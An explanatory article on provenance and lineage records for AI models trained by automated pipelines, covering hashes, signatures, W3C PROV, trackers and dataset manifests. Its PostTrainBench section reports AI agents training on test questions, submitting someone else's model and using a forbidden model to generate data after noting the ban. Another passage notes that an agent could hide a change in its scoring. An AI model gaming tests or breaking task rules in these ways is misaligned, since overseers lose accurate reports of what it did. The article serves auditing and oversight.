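# Provenance and lineage records for automatically produced AI models

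## What a lineage record is and what an auditor asks of it

A lineage record is a stored account of how a developer or an automated pipeline made one AI model. It lists the data, code, settings, parent models and test results, as well as the decision that selected the model. A pipeline is software that prepares data and then trains, tests and selects models. It may include AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that write and run code on their own. An auditor is a person or AI system that took no part in making the model and examines how it was made, usually because something has gone wrong.

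Related fields have other names for much the same thing as a lineage record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an "audit trail" from which an organisation can work out what changed, when, and who authorised it. In a hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which fine-tuned version was answering customers, what settings it used and who approved it. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers (software that stores each run's settings and results), configuration files and email threads. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* also asks for the reason behind each change, and warns that a large project's logs and stored files can run to terabytes.

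### Training, runs and checkpoints

Most current AI models are neural networks, whose behavior depends on numbers called weights. A small language model has about four billion of them. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model a batch of examples, measuring the error in its outputs and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. In the simplest version, each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇L(*w*), where L(*w*) is the error, ∇L(*w*) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training a large model takes millions of these steps.

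A person or program, rather than the training process, sets η, the number of examples per batch and the number of passes over the data. Such settings are called hyperparameters. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task. The model that supplies the starting weights is the parent model. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation job. A checkpoint is the model's weights as saved at one moment of training, so a single run can leave dozens of checkpoints, each a slightly different model.

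### Content hashes and digital signatures

A content hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of a 100-gigabyte weights file gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct two files with the same one. A hash in a lineage record therefore identifies one exact dataset, unlike a file name such as "chats_final_v2". *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift in lineage tracking from editable logs towards hashes that bind datasets, scripts, settings and weights together, so that an undocumented change to any of them can be detected.

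A digital signature connects a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone can have. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Checking software takes the hash, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. A yes means that a holder of the private key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. The signature identifies a key, not a person. If a pipeline automatically signs everything it produces, a valid signature does not show that a person reviewed the file.

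### Candidate 17 and the five questions

Take an invented pipeline. It starts from a base model, B, and fine-tunes it 40 times over a weekend, each time with a different mix of data and different hyperparameters. The results are 40 candidates, models that the pipeline produced and considered for release. It tests them all and releases candidate 17. A month later candidate 17 starts giving customers bad advice, and an auditor has to find out why. Five questions cover most of that job:

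1. What went in?
2. What did the pipeline do to it?
3. Which models does it descend from?
4. What else did the pipeline try?
5. Who or what chose it, and by what rule?

Real pipelines already come close to this. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small base model, a target test, one GPU, internet access and ten hours, and asked them to fine-tune the model to score as high as possible on the test. The agents were not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model. They date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer agents are stronger. The experiment is useful here because the researchers examined each run's scripts and data as well as its score.

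Those scripts show that some agents trained on test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and repeated them ten times as training data. Any accurate list of inputs would reveal this. Claude Opus 4.6's case is harder to detect. It loaded a public dataset called CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, which contains problems derived from HumanEval, one of the coding tests in the experiment. The dataset's name doesn't indicate this, so an auditor needs the contents, or a hash that leads to them. The scores don't help an auditor detect contamination, because training on the test raises them. Rank and colleagues had a language model read the code of every run, and among the agents they added later it raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. They note that it may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

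A trace (the step-by-step record of a run) can show what the pipeline did that the finished weights leave out. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.5 was fine-tuning a four-billion-weight model for HumanEval. It began with two passes over 203,178 examples and hit a time limit 38% of the way through. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and the model solved 28.7% of the test problems. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more, on up to 30,000 examples for two passes, and the model reached 37.3%. An auditor with only the last checkpoint could not tell that the earlier attempts existed, or that the dataset shrank because of a time limit.

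A model's descent includes its parent model and any teacher models whose outputs served as training data. After several failed attempts at fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen3-1.7B, an off-the-shelf model that someone else had already tuned. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training text with GPT-4o mini, hours after noting that the rules forbade it. A form with only one field for "base model" would miss both Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-4o mini.

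The fourth question is about the other 39 candidates. Agents seldom stop at one attempt. Opus 4.6, for example, wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task. The discarded candidates matter because the best of 40 scores is partly due to luck, and because an auditor can compare candidates to look for the source of a problem. If candidate 22 had the same settings as candidate 17 but lacked one dataset, and it gives good advice, that dataset may be the cause of candidate 17's bad advice.

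An auditor also needs to know how the released model was chosen. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that safety thresholds and promotion criteria belong in the lineage alongside data and code, because changing a threshold can change which model ships even when every training input stays the same. Suppose the pipeline's rule was to release the highest-scoring candidate that refused at least 95% of harmful requests. With a threshold of 97%, candidate 17 might have failed and candidate 31 been released instead. The auditor needs the rule, the scores it was applied to, and the name of whoever set the threshold.

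Cesarano and Monperrus arrange all this as a lineage graph. Its nodes are artifacts (stored objects such as datasets, scripts and weights), and its edges are the operations that turn some artifacts into others. An auditor can trace the graph backwards from candidate 17 to B and the training data, or forwards from a dataset later found to be bad to every candidate derived from it.

### Why automation raises the stakes

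When people train models by hand, part of the lineage is in their memory. An auditor can ask an engineer why she halved the learning rate, and she may well know. An unattended pipeline has no engineer to ask, and questioning the agent is a poor substitute. In the GPT-4o mini case, Rank and colleagues think the prohibition had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the text it can take into account at one time, before the agent violated it. Whatever remains in the context is lost when the session ends, unless other software has saved it.

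This gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Rank and colleagues put the GPU cost of one ten-hour session at about $30 at most, so 40 small candidates would cost about $1,200 at most. At that price there is little reason to stop at 40, and no one is going to follow even 40 training histories over a weekend.

The worry can be traced to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which described advanced AI as a large collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. On this view, the system that builds AI is itself a product of AI research. Drexler meant much of this as reassurance. He distinguished human participation in research, which can slow it down, from guidance (setting objectives and assessing results) and monitoring (watching in order to intervene). He argued that guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the development loop, so faster development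 need not be less safe. But people outside the loop can monitor only what comes out of it, and Drexler did not specify what that monitoring would consist of. Checking lineage records is one possible form.

Some of this has since happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In one project, Claude agents spent 800 cumulative hours studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, while two human researchers closed roughly 23% in about a week. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot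 check code as fast as Claude writes it.

A company may also hold good evidence that outsiders never see. The evaluation organisation METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Auditors need records of how a model was made, but those records are also trade secrets, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

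### Symbolic and trained artifacts

The lineage record matters more because an auditor cannot tell what candidate 17 does by reading its contents. Cesarano and Monperrus call training scripts, prompt templates and configuration files symbolic artifacts. These specify behaviour in explicit logic, so a competent reader can infer the behaviour from the contents. Checkpoints, and whatever developers derive from them, are trained artifacts. Their behaviour depends on learned numbers, shaped by data and chance, and inspection alone does not reveal it. An auditor can run candidate 17 and test it, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

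An auditor can use hashes to check that both the script and the weights match the record. The auditor can then read the script, but a match on the weights gives no information about the process that produced them.

The auditor also cannot verify the record by retraining the model and comparing the weights. Computers round when they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and GPUs do not always add in the same order. Over millions of steps the differences compound, and two runs of an identical procedure end with different weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. With compiled software, by contrast, an engineer can in principle rerun the build and regenerate its log. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a trained model's record is the only authoritative account of its origin, which is a little strong, since an auditor can check some entries against the weights. But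 if nobody wrote down the 40 data mixes during that weekend, no later test will recover them all.

### Complete, authentic and true

A good record is complete, authentic and true, three properties that people tend to confuse. A record is complete if it covers every run, input and decision it should cover. It is authentic if the stated party made it at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. It is true if its contents match what happened.

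Archivists drew part of this distinction long ago. Duranti (2001), in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*, calls a record reliable when its content can stand for the facts, and authentic when it is provably what it claims to be. Duranti counts completeness of form towards reliability, while the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for digital archives, puts completeness under integrity, along with freedom from alteration. For pipelines, completeness should be treated separately because it is so easy to leave things out.

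Candidate 17's record could have some of these properties and lack others. It might describe candidate 17 correctly in every line and carry a valid signature but omit the other 39 candidates, which would make it authentic and true but incomplete. If an engineer instead kept a full and accurate account of all 40 in an unsigned spreadsheet that half the company can edit, the record would be complete and true, but the auditor would have no way to know that. The record could also have an entry in every field and a valid signature but be false, because the pipeline wrote "no test data" when the training set contained test questions.

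The third version misleads people because a green tick next to a signature looks like confirmation that the signed statement is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that under C2PA, a standard for signed statements about the origin of images and other media, a valid signature certifies which key signed the metadata and that the metadata has stayed the same, but not that the metadata is true. In a short proof of the general case, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two worlds with the same keys and the same signed bytes, where the signed statement is true in one and false in the other. A verifier who has only the signed statement sees identical evidence in both worlds, so they must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. To tell the two worlds apart, the verifier needs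 evidence from another source, such as a log kept by software that the agent does not control.

Missing entries and weak custody can be just as damaging, even if nobody lied. Duranti describes how a Canadian inquiry into the deployment of the country's forces to Somalia asked in 1996 for the message logs of the national defence operations centre. Some entries were blank, and some serial numbers were missing or duplicated. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out, because the centre had no standard procedure for the log, its security was ineffective, nobody audited the system, and staff tended to bypass it because it was awkward to use. The commissioners concluded that neither they nor later researchers could rely on the logs as a record of what had passed through the centre.

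## Recording code, settings and results for each training run

An experiment tracker takes less effort to maintain than the Canadian operations centre's log did. A developer adds a few lines to the training script, and the tracker then collects settings, measurements and files during the run. *ML Metadata* (Mathes and Polyzotis, 2021), a Google blog post about one such tool, reported that the tool works best when the training system logs the full lineage automatically, because recording the history then takes no extra effort. No tracker records everything automatically, though, so an auditor has to know which entries the software collected and which someone had to remember to add.

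### From the start of a run to its final score

When candidate 17's run starts, the tracker gives it an ID and records the time, the command and the version of the code. Most developers keep code in Git, which stores successive versions of a project and identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash. If someone edited the code after the last commit, the hash doesn't identify the code that ran. DerivaML is a tool that links runs to commits, and *Git Workflow*, from its manual, therefore tells users to always commit before running.

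Some trackers also save uncommitted edits. *Enable or disable Git tracking*, from the manual for Neptune, a tracker that has since shut down, lists a "dirty" flag for uncommitted edits and a patch file that contains them. The patch may still omit a helper script that an agent has just written, because Git's ordinary diff command skips files that nobody has added to Git.

The record also needs the run's configuration, meaning the hyperparameters, the locations of the input files and the random seed. A training program shuffles its examples using a random number generator, and the seed is the starting number that determines the generator's whole sequence. Without the seed, an auditor who has the exact dataset still doesn't know the order in which the program used the examples. Large programs often have several generators, for example one in Python and one on each GPU, so a single "seed" field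 may not cover them all.

The record should also cover the software that the training script depends on. A container image packages the system files and libraries that a program runs with. A name like "train:latest" can later point to a different image, so the record should hold the image's content hash. The GPU driver is normally installed on the host machine, outside the container, so it needs its own entry.

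Hardware layout can change the training even when the script and configuration file stay the same. Suppose each GPU processes 8 examples at a time, and the program averages the results from all GPUs before it adjusts the weights. Each step then uses 64 examples on 8 GPUs, but only 32 on 4 GPUs.

While the run trains, the tracker stores the error and the learning rate at each step, along with readings such as GPU load. An auditor can use these records to find the step at which something went wrong. When the program saves a checkpoint, the tracker should store the checkpoint's hash, its step number and a link to the run. To continue a run exactly, the checkpoint must also hold the state of the random generators, the position in the dataset, and the running averages that the program uses to scale its adjustments to the model. The link to the run can be missing, since Databricks lists the ID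 of the run that created a model as an optional field for models logged with MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker.

The record of an evaluation score should include the checkpoint's hash, the test set version, the commit of the evaluation code and anything else that affects the answers, such as the wording of the prompts. Trackers tend to reduce this record to one number per run. In Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial tracker, that number is by default the last value logged, but W&B's *Overview* shows how a script can replace it with the best one. If candidate 17's accuracy peaked at step 800 and training continued to step 1,000, the results table could show the step-800 score for a run whose released weights come from step 1,000.

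### Candidate 17 in W3C PROV

A list of facts about a run is easier to search and to combine with other lists if the links between the facts have fixed meanings. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for such links. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three types of thing and seven core relations that connect them. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset or a file of weights. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

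Candidate 17's record could look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Training run 17 (Saturday 02:10 to 04:45, 8 GPUs on one machine, driver 580.65) | used | Base model B, hash 5e1a |
| Training run 17 | used | Data mix 17, hash c07d |
| Training run 17 | used | Training code, commit 9f3c, with patch file 88b1 |
| Training run 17 | used | Settings: learning rate 0.00001, 64 examples per step, 2 passes, seed 1717 |
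| Training run 17 | used | Container image, hash 3b9f |
| Weights 17, hash a4d2 | wasGeneratedBy | Training run 17 |
| Weights 17 | wasDerivedFrom | Base model B and data mix 17 |
| Evaluation 17 | used | Weights 17, test set version 3, evaluation code at commit 41ab |
| Evaluation 17 | wasInformedBy | Training run 17 |
| Scores 17 | wasGeneratedBy | Evaluation 17 |
| Training run 17 and evaluation 17 | wasAssociatedWith | Pipeline software, version 2.3 |
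| Weights 17 | wasAttributedTo | Pipeline software, version 2.3 |
| Pipeline software | actedOnBehalfOf | The company's model team |

The last row matters more for an automated pipeline than for a hand-run one. Under PROV, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department. The department's request may matter a great deal even if it doesn't matter which student published the page.

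Derivation is the hardest relation to get right. If a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, Moreau and Missier would not normally call the painting a derivation from that paint. Similarly, a training run may load a validation set to print a score every hundred steps. The run used that set, but the weights don't derive from it unless the pipeline also used the score to decide when to stop. PROV has no rule for such cases, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

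Because a PROV entity has "fixed aspects", a data file that grows every night is a new entity each night. A record that lists it as one entity can't show which version went into candidate 17. PROV also lets people bundle a set of statements and describe the bundle's origin, so an auditor can look up who wrote the record and when.

PROV has no vocabulary for machine learning. *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2021) extends PROV with types such as training stages, hyperparameters and model evaluations. In one database query, selecting the training stage took one clause with the extension and four without it.

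### Four trackers compared

MLflow and W&B organize their records around individual training runs, while Google's ML Metadata library organizes them around the lineage graph (TensorFlow, *ML Metadata*). yProv4ML, a research library from the University of Trento and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, writes its records directly in PROV (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025, *yProv4ML*).

| Tool | Automatic | By hand | Moving the records |
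|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Script name, Git commit, branch and repository; uncommitted changes after an opt-in call | Settings and metrics, unless the developer turns on automatic logging for a supported library; origin of outside models | Own format; a separate converter, MLflow2PROV, produces PROV |
| W&B | GPU and CPU load, console output; commit, patch and package list with an account setting on | Settings, datasets, metrics, model files and their descriptions | Own format; local copy that syncs to W&B's cloud or a private server |
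| ML Metadata | Full lineage inside Google's own pipeline systems; little when used alone | Every input, output and step | Own layout in a standard database |
| yProv4ML | Environment variables and required libraries | Datasets, settings, metrics, checkpoints | PROV-JSON, a text format for PROV that other tools can read |

The entries in the "automatic" column depend on software versions and account settings. According to an older MLflow manual, the commit hash is recorded only for runs packaged as an MLflow Project. Newer MLflow documentation describes a single call that captures the commit, branch and uncommitted changes, but for versions of language-model applications, not training runs. According to W&B's *Overview*, recording the commit depends on a setting called Code Saving, while W&B's *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* describes it as automatic whenever the script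 runs inside a Git folder. An auditor should check that each run has a recorded commit. W&B also hides the commit and the launch command from external users, even in public projects, so an outside auditor needs an account with access.

The accuracy of a manual entry depends on the person or program that makes it. In the W&B manual's example of saving a model, the developer hard-codes the dataset's name and an accuracy of 0.95 in the script. If the script later trains on a different dataset and nobody updates the line, the new model will be recorded under the old dataset's name.

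ML Metadata has a similar weakness. The developer registers a dataset as an artifact, opens an "execution" for the training job, declares the dataset as its input, trains the model, declares the weights as output and marks the job complete. The library builds a lineage graph from these declarations, so if the script reads a second file that nobody declared, the graph has no link to it. Records can also be lost because, according to TensorFlow, the library's remote server defaults to a temporary in-memory database that keeps nothing between calls.

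Padovani and colleagues note that MLflow users have to invent a tag to record the origin of a model that comes from elsewhere. A pipeline that submits someone else's tuned model, as Kimi K2.5 did, would need that tag, and no common standard specifies what it should contain. The library that Padovani and colleagues built still needs a logging call for each dataset and checkpoint, and it is mainly for PyTorch, one of several training frameworks.

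A platform can also build the record outside the training script. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a European cloud platform for scientific AI that builds the record through its automated release process, so users can't skip it by leaving out a logging call. According to the paper, yProv captures finer detail because its tools record while the job runs, but that approach best suits settings where one team manages the whole pipeline.

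Moving records between tools is still difficult. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) complain in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that most popular frameworks write provenance in proprietary formats. Even similar graphs can use the same term differently. In PROV, "attribution" links an entity to a responsible agent, while in ML Metadata it links an artifact to a context, such as a project or an experiment. A converter that matched terms by name would therefore record a project as a responsible agent.

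A record kept only in a hosted tracker can be lost when the service closes. OpenAI agreed to buy the tracker company Neptune, whose software it had used to compare thousands of runs. Neptune gave users of its hosted service three months to leave and published an export tool, with a notice on its documentation site that exports could take days to weeks. The service closed on 6 March 2026, and according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, users can no longer recover or export their data. A company that had kept candidate 17's only record there and missed the deadline would have lost that record while the model was still running.

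### What recording costs

Developers worry that a tracker will slow training down. Souza and colleagues measured the slowdown on an oil-and-gas task, training networks to recognise geological structures in seismic images. Their abstract mentions a cluster with 946 GPUs and an overhead below 1%, but the test used 48 GPUs. Their earlier conference paper, *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019), also describes a 48-GPU testbed. Eight training jobs ran in parallel while the tracker logged the start and end of every batch, about 15,000 events per job. With the fastest settings, recording added 8.6 seconds to 21.3 minutes, or 0.67%. Keeping a backup copy on disk barely changed the time, and Souza and colleagues suggest it may be worth having.

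At that rate, recording the whole weekend of candidate 17's pipeline would add about $8 to a GPU bill of at most $1,200. The rate may be different for this pipeline, since the GPUs in the study are now very old. Recording adds roughly 0.6 milliseconds per event, which would be a larger share of the running time for a faster batch. The share should be smaller for large language models, because a step can take several seconds.

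Recent measurements at larger scale come mostly from performance tracing, which engineers use to find slow machines and which gathers far more data than a lineage record needs. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent has run for over six months on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The system times every kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, and adds less than 2% to training time. That figure comes from tests on 8 and 32 GPUs, so the overhead at full scale is still an extrapolation. PyTorch's built-in profiler, left on throughout, added 20% to 44% and eventually ran out of memory. With NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, training on 8 GPUs produced invalid numbers at the tenth step, and training on 32 GPUs froze. Neither problem occurred without the profiler, so a poorly chosen recording tool can ruin a training run.

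Storage is a bigger constraint than speed. *Flare* (2025) reports that full profiling of a 70-billion-weight model on 512 GPUs wrote 5.5 gigabytes per training step. Zhou and colleagues cut 10.6 megabytes of raw data per GPU per step to 18.7 kilobytes of summaries, which still comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a minute on 10,000 GPUs. ByteDance's tracing system, described in *Mycroft* (2025), collects about 3 terabytes a day from a job of that size and deletes it after one day. That is long enough to find a broken network link, but the data would not be available for an audit a month later.

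Lineage records take up far less space than model checkpoints. One yProv4ML file took up 39.8 megabytes as text, and Padovani and colleagues got it below 3 megabytes by moving the measurements into a format designed for numbers. Even at the original size, records for 40 runs would need only 1.6 gigabytes. A model with four billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 8 gigabytes, so 20 checkpoints from each of 40 runs would need 6.4 terabytes, not counting the extra state needed to resume training. A pipeline can therefore keep every run's record long after it has deleted most of the weights.

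### Where capture breaks

Changes to the environment can easily go unrecorded. People set up a training machine with a long series of commands, and Padovani and colleagues note that the person who ran them may forget them. They plan to have yProv4ML save the commands and their output, and say that an experiment cannot yet be rerun from its record alone. A package list saved at the start of a run also becomes inaccurate if an agent installs a different library version halfway through.

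Records of data preparation have similar gaps. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, argue that MLflow, W&B and similar tools aren't built to record preprocessing steps. They logged those steps with yProv4ML for a simple linear regression, repeated them in Excel and got the same formula. This result is encouraging, but neural network training, unlike linear regression, doesn't have a single best answer for a given dataset.

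Trainers often interrupt a run, change its settings and resubmit it, as Souza and colleagues observe. If the restarted job gets a new ID, candidate 17's history is split across two records, and an auditor who finds only the later one will miss the earlier training. If it keeps the old ID, the new settings may overwrite the old ones. PROV can represent the restarted run as two activities, one that generated the intermediate checkpoint and another that used it. Each activity needs its own hardware entry, because resuming on 4 GPUs instead of 8 may halve the batch size. Each also needs the position in the dataset, so that an auditor can tell whether any examples were repeated.

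People can also change artifacts without going through the tracker. Suppose an engineer corrects 200 labels in a data file and saves it under the same name. The example in TensorFlow's manual identifies a dataset by its path, so the graph would look the same after the correction. A content hash would reveal that the file had changed, but finding out what changed would require a saved copy of the old version.

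Evaluation code can also change between candidates. For example, a pipeline might score its first 20 candidates with a lenient program that accepts any answer mentioning the correct option, then switch to a strict one. If candidate 17 gets 71% under the lenient program and candidate 31 gets 70% under the strict one, candidate 17 wins, although it might have scored 66% under the strict program. The evaluation commit in each record lets an auditor notice the switch, but someone has to score both candidates again with the same code to compare them fairly. In an unattended pipeline, the agent may have written both the scoring program and the logging calls, and so decided whether the records would show the switch.

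Finally, most of these records can still be edited. ML Metadata's example marks a job as complete by overwriting its earlier entry, and the data is stored in an ordinary database that anyone with write access can alter. Databricks lists a "last updated" time for each logged model, which would show that something changed but not the earlier value. Unless the company keeps its records in a store that shows such edits, an engineer could change candidate 17's seed or score after the complaints began, and the auditor would find only the new value.

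## Identifying the training data

Candidate 17's record has one row for its training data: data mix 17, hash c07d. The company keeps its customer conversations in a file called "support-chats", which grows every night. Candidate 17 trained early on Saturday, and candidate 31 trained on Sunday. If their records gave only the file's name, the two candidates would appear to have trained on the same data.

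Public dataset names are unreliable too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the dataset names that developers had listed for models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Many names were incomplete. Some, for example, left out the organisation that published the dataset. The researchers could match 10,193 of the 12,514 names to a dataset on the site, but not the remaining names, which made up almost one in five.

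### What a manifest contains

A manifest lists the files in a dataset, with a content hash for each. Anyone who has the manifest's own hash can check the list, and then use the list to check the files. In data mix 17, c07d could be the hash of a manifest like this, with some extra entries about how the pipeline used the files:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Support chats | Export from Friday 23:00; 31 files, each with its SHA-256 hash |
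| Policy questions | Version 12; one file of 4,000 questions and answers, hash 7d20 |
| Filters | Drop chats with fewer than 4 messages; drop chats that quality model Q (hash e6b1) scores below 0.7 |
| Proportions | 16,000 examples from each source |
| Order | List of the 64,000 example IDs used over two passes, hash 19fa |

The second filter, Q, is a model, so the manifest needs Q's hash as well as the threshold, because a newer version might keep different chats. A manifest of the unfiltered data also helps, because it shows what Q removed. If Q gave low scores to every chat in which a customer disputed a refund, candidate 17 would have been trained on none of those chats, and the filtered files alone would not show that they were missing.

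Proportions matter because a pipeline can use the same files in different amounts. There are only 4,000 policy questions, so the pipeline repeats each one four times per pass to get 16,000 examples, or eight times over the two passes. With a split of 90% chats and 10% policy questions, it would need only 3,200 questions per pass and wouldn't have to repeat any within a pass. One outdated refund rule could do more damage in the first mix than in the second, although the two file lists are identical.

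The order of examples affects the result because each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the order, or with the division into training and test sets, and suggests a separate list of hashes for each set. A random seed reproduces the order only if the shuffling code and its settings stay the same. Saving the order itself is safer and takes about half a megabyte for 64,000 eight-byte IDs.

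### Versioning tools

DVC is an open-source tool that extends Git to files too large for Git to handle well. In an example from DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*, a developer adds a folder with two pictures. DVC hashes each picture and stores it under its hash. It writes a list of the two file names with their hashes, and hashes that list. The developer commits to Git a small text file containing the list's hash, so one commit identifies both the code and the data.

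DVC supports only MD5 hashes for the files it tracks, and researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. This won't happen by accident, but someone who supplies training data could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash, train on the harmful one and show an auditor the harmless one. A lineage record should therefore also include SHA-256 hashes.

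lakeFS (2025) took over the DVC project in November 2025. Its own tool, also called lakeFS, versions whole collections of files in cloud storage. Each commit is a fixed snapshot with an ID computed from all its contents. Files that haven't changed since the last commit stay where they are, so 40 data mixes that share most of their files don't need 40 copies. The index of files is economical too. From two customers' storage inventories, lakeFS estimates that 5% to 20% of the index changes in a day, so with 20 commits a day each one would rewrite 1% at most. The lineage record should hold the commit ID, because a branch name such as "main" always points to the newest commit.

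By default lakeFS keeps old data forever, but companies often delete data to save money or protect privacy. The example settings in lakeFS's *Garbage Collection* keep a file for 21 days after someone deletes or replaces it on the main branch, and for 7 days on a development branch. The complaints about candidate 17 came after a month. If the pipeline had replaced the Friday export on the following Monday, the clean-up job could already have removed it. The commit would still list the missing files, so the auditor could identify them, but any attempt to read them would return the error "410 Gone".

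If the record contains a separate hash for each file, the auditor can still check the other 30 files after the company deletes one to erase a conversation at a customer's request. With a single hash for the whole export, the auditor could check none of them.

### Describing a dataset

A hash identifies data without describing it. The hash c07d doesn't show whether the training mix contains test questions, and comparing hashes won't find questions that have been reworded. To check for them, a reader needs a written description of the data or the files themselves.

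MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. A description must include the dataset's name, licence, creator, publication date and web address. The version is only recommended, and file hashes are optional, though MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets that have versions. A description can therefore meet the standard without identifying the data. Auditors should recompute any hashes they are given, because even in the specification's first example, the SHA-256 fields contain 32 characters instead of 64.

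For files that are still changing, MLCommons advises leaving out the hash until the file is final and keeping the same version number when new data arrives in the same format. This suits the specification's example, a public table of stock prices. For the support chats, it would leave an auditor with no hash and a version number that never changed, so the pipeline should save its own snapshot before training.

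Croissant uses PROV to describe where data came from, at any level from the whole dataset to a single value. One example links each image's label to the person who wrote it. If 200 labels in candidate 17's data turned out to be wrong, such links would show whether one annotator or labelling program had written them all.

Apache Sourcelume, a newer open-source project, adds signing and a registry to existing dataset-description standards instead of inventing another vocabulary, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026). In *Tiny model, full provenance*, Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) describe two types of record, the first of which covers a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. They tried this type on a Danish training corpus, DFM Mímir, and checked the entries against tables in the publisher's own report.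 This tests whether the format can hold the information, but not whether the report is accurate.

The second type covers a model. The developer lists the datasets used, with a count of tokens (words or pieces of words) and a share for each. Shares of tokens can differ a lot from shares of examples. If a support chat averages 600 tokens and a policy question 60, data mix 17 is half policy questions by examples but only 9% by tokens.

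The developer also marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that an honest refusal to disclose is information worth publishing, and recording it lets an auditor distinguish a refusal from a form the developer forgot to fill in. But Sourcelume doesn't check whether claims are true, so a developer could leave out a dataset and still mark the disclosure as complete.

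### How reliable existing labels are

Audits of dataset licences give some idea of how carefully people fill in such fields. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit in which legal and AI experts traced the sources and licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases, according to Nierbeck and Goodyear. Some also listed datasets under more permissive terms than the datasets' creators intended.

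Jewitt and colleagues studied a larger and more recent sample of 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. They searched the files for the licence text rather than relying on the label. Among datasets with a permissive label such as MIT or Apache-2.0, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. This test is strict, since a page that only names the licence would fail it, but such licences do require anyone who redistributes the work to include the text. Of the models trained on datasets that had both the text and a copyright notice, only about 28% kept the notice.

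These figures cover only models that declare their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face do so, and it's unclear whether their developers are more careful about licences than the rest. An auditor has no declared dataset to look up for the other 93%.

Licences also affect whether an auditor can check a hash. A company may be licensed to train on a dataset but not to share it. The auditor could then buy a copy from the publisher and compare hashes, if the publisher still sells the same version. For private data such as the support chats, the auditor may have to compute the hashes on the company's machines.

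### Tracing individual examples

A manifest shows that a file was available to the training program, but a customer may want to know whether the program used one particular conversation. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system built to answer such questions. It replaces each person's ID with a hash and logs whether that person's data was used for training, validation or testing. During training it logs times, model versions and the amount of computation used. At selected checkpoints it also logs scores that estimate how much one example influenced the model's output on another. For models that combine several kinds of input, it can log how much weight the model gave each kind. It publishes a hash computed from the whole batch of logs (a Merkle root) on a blockchain, so that later edits to the logs can be detected.

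An authorized auditor enters a person's hashed ID and gets back that person's entries, with proof that they match the published hash. For one participant in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the system returned the person's role in training, the time of each logged event and the last pass that used their brain scan.

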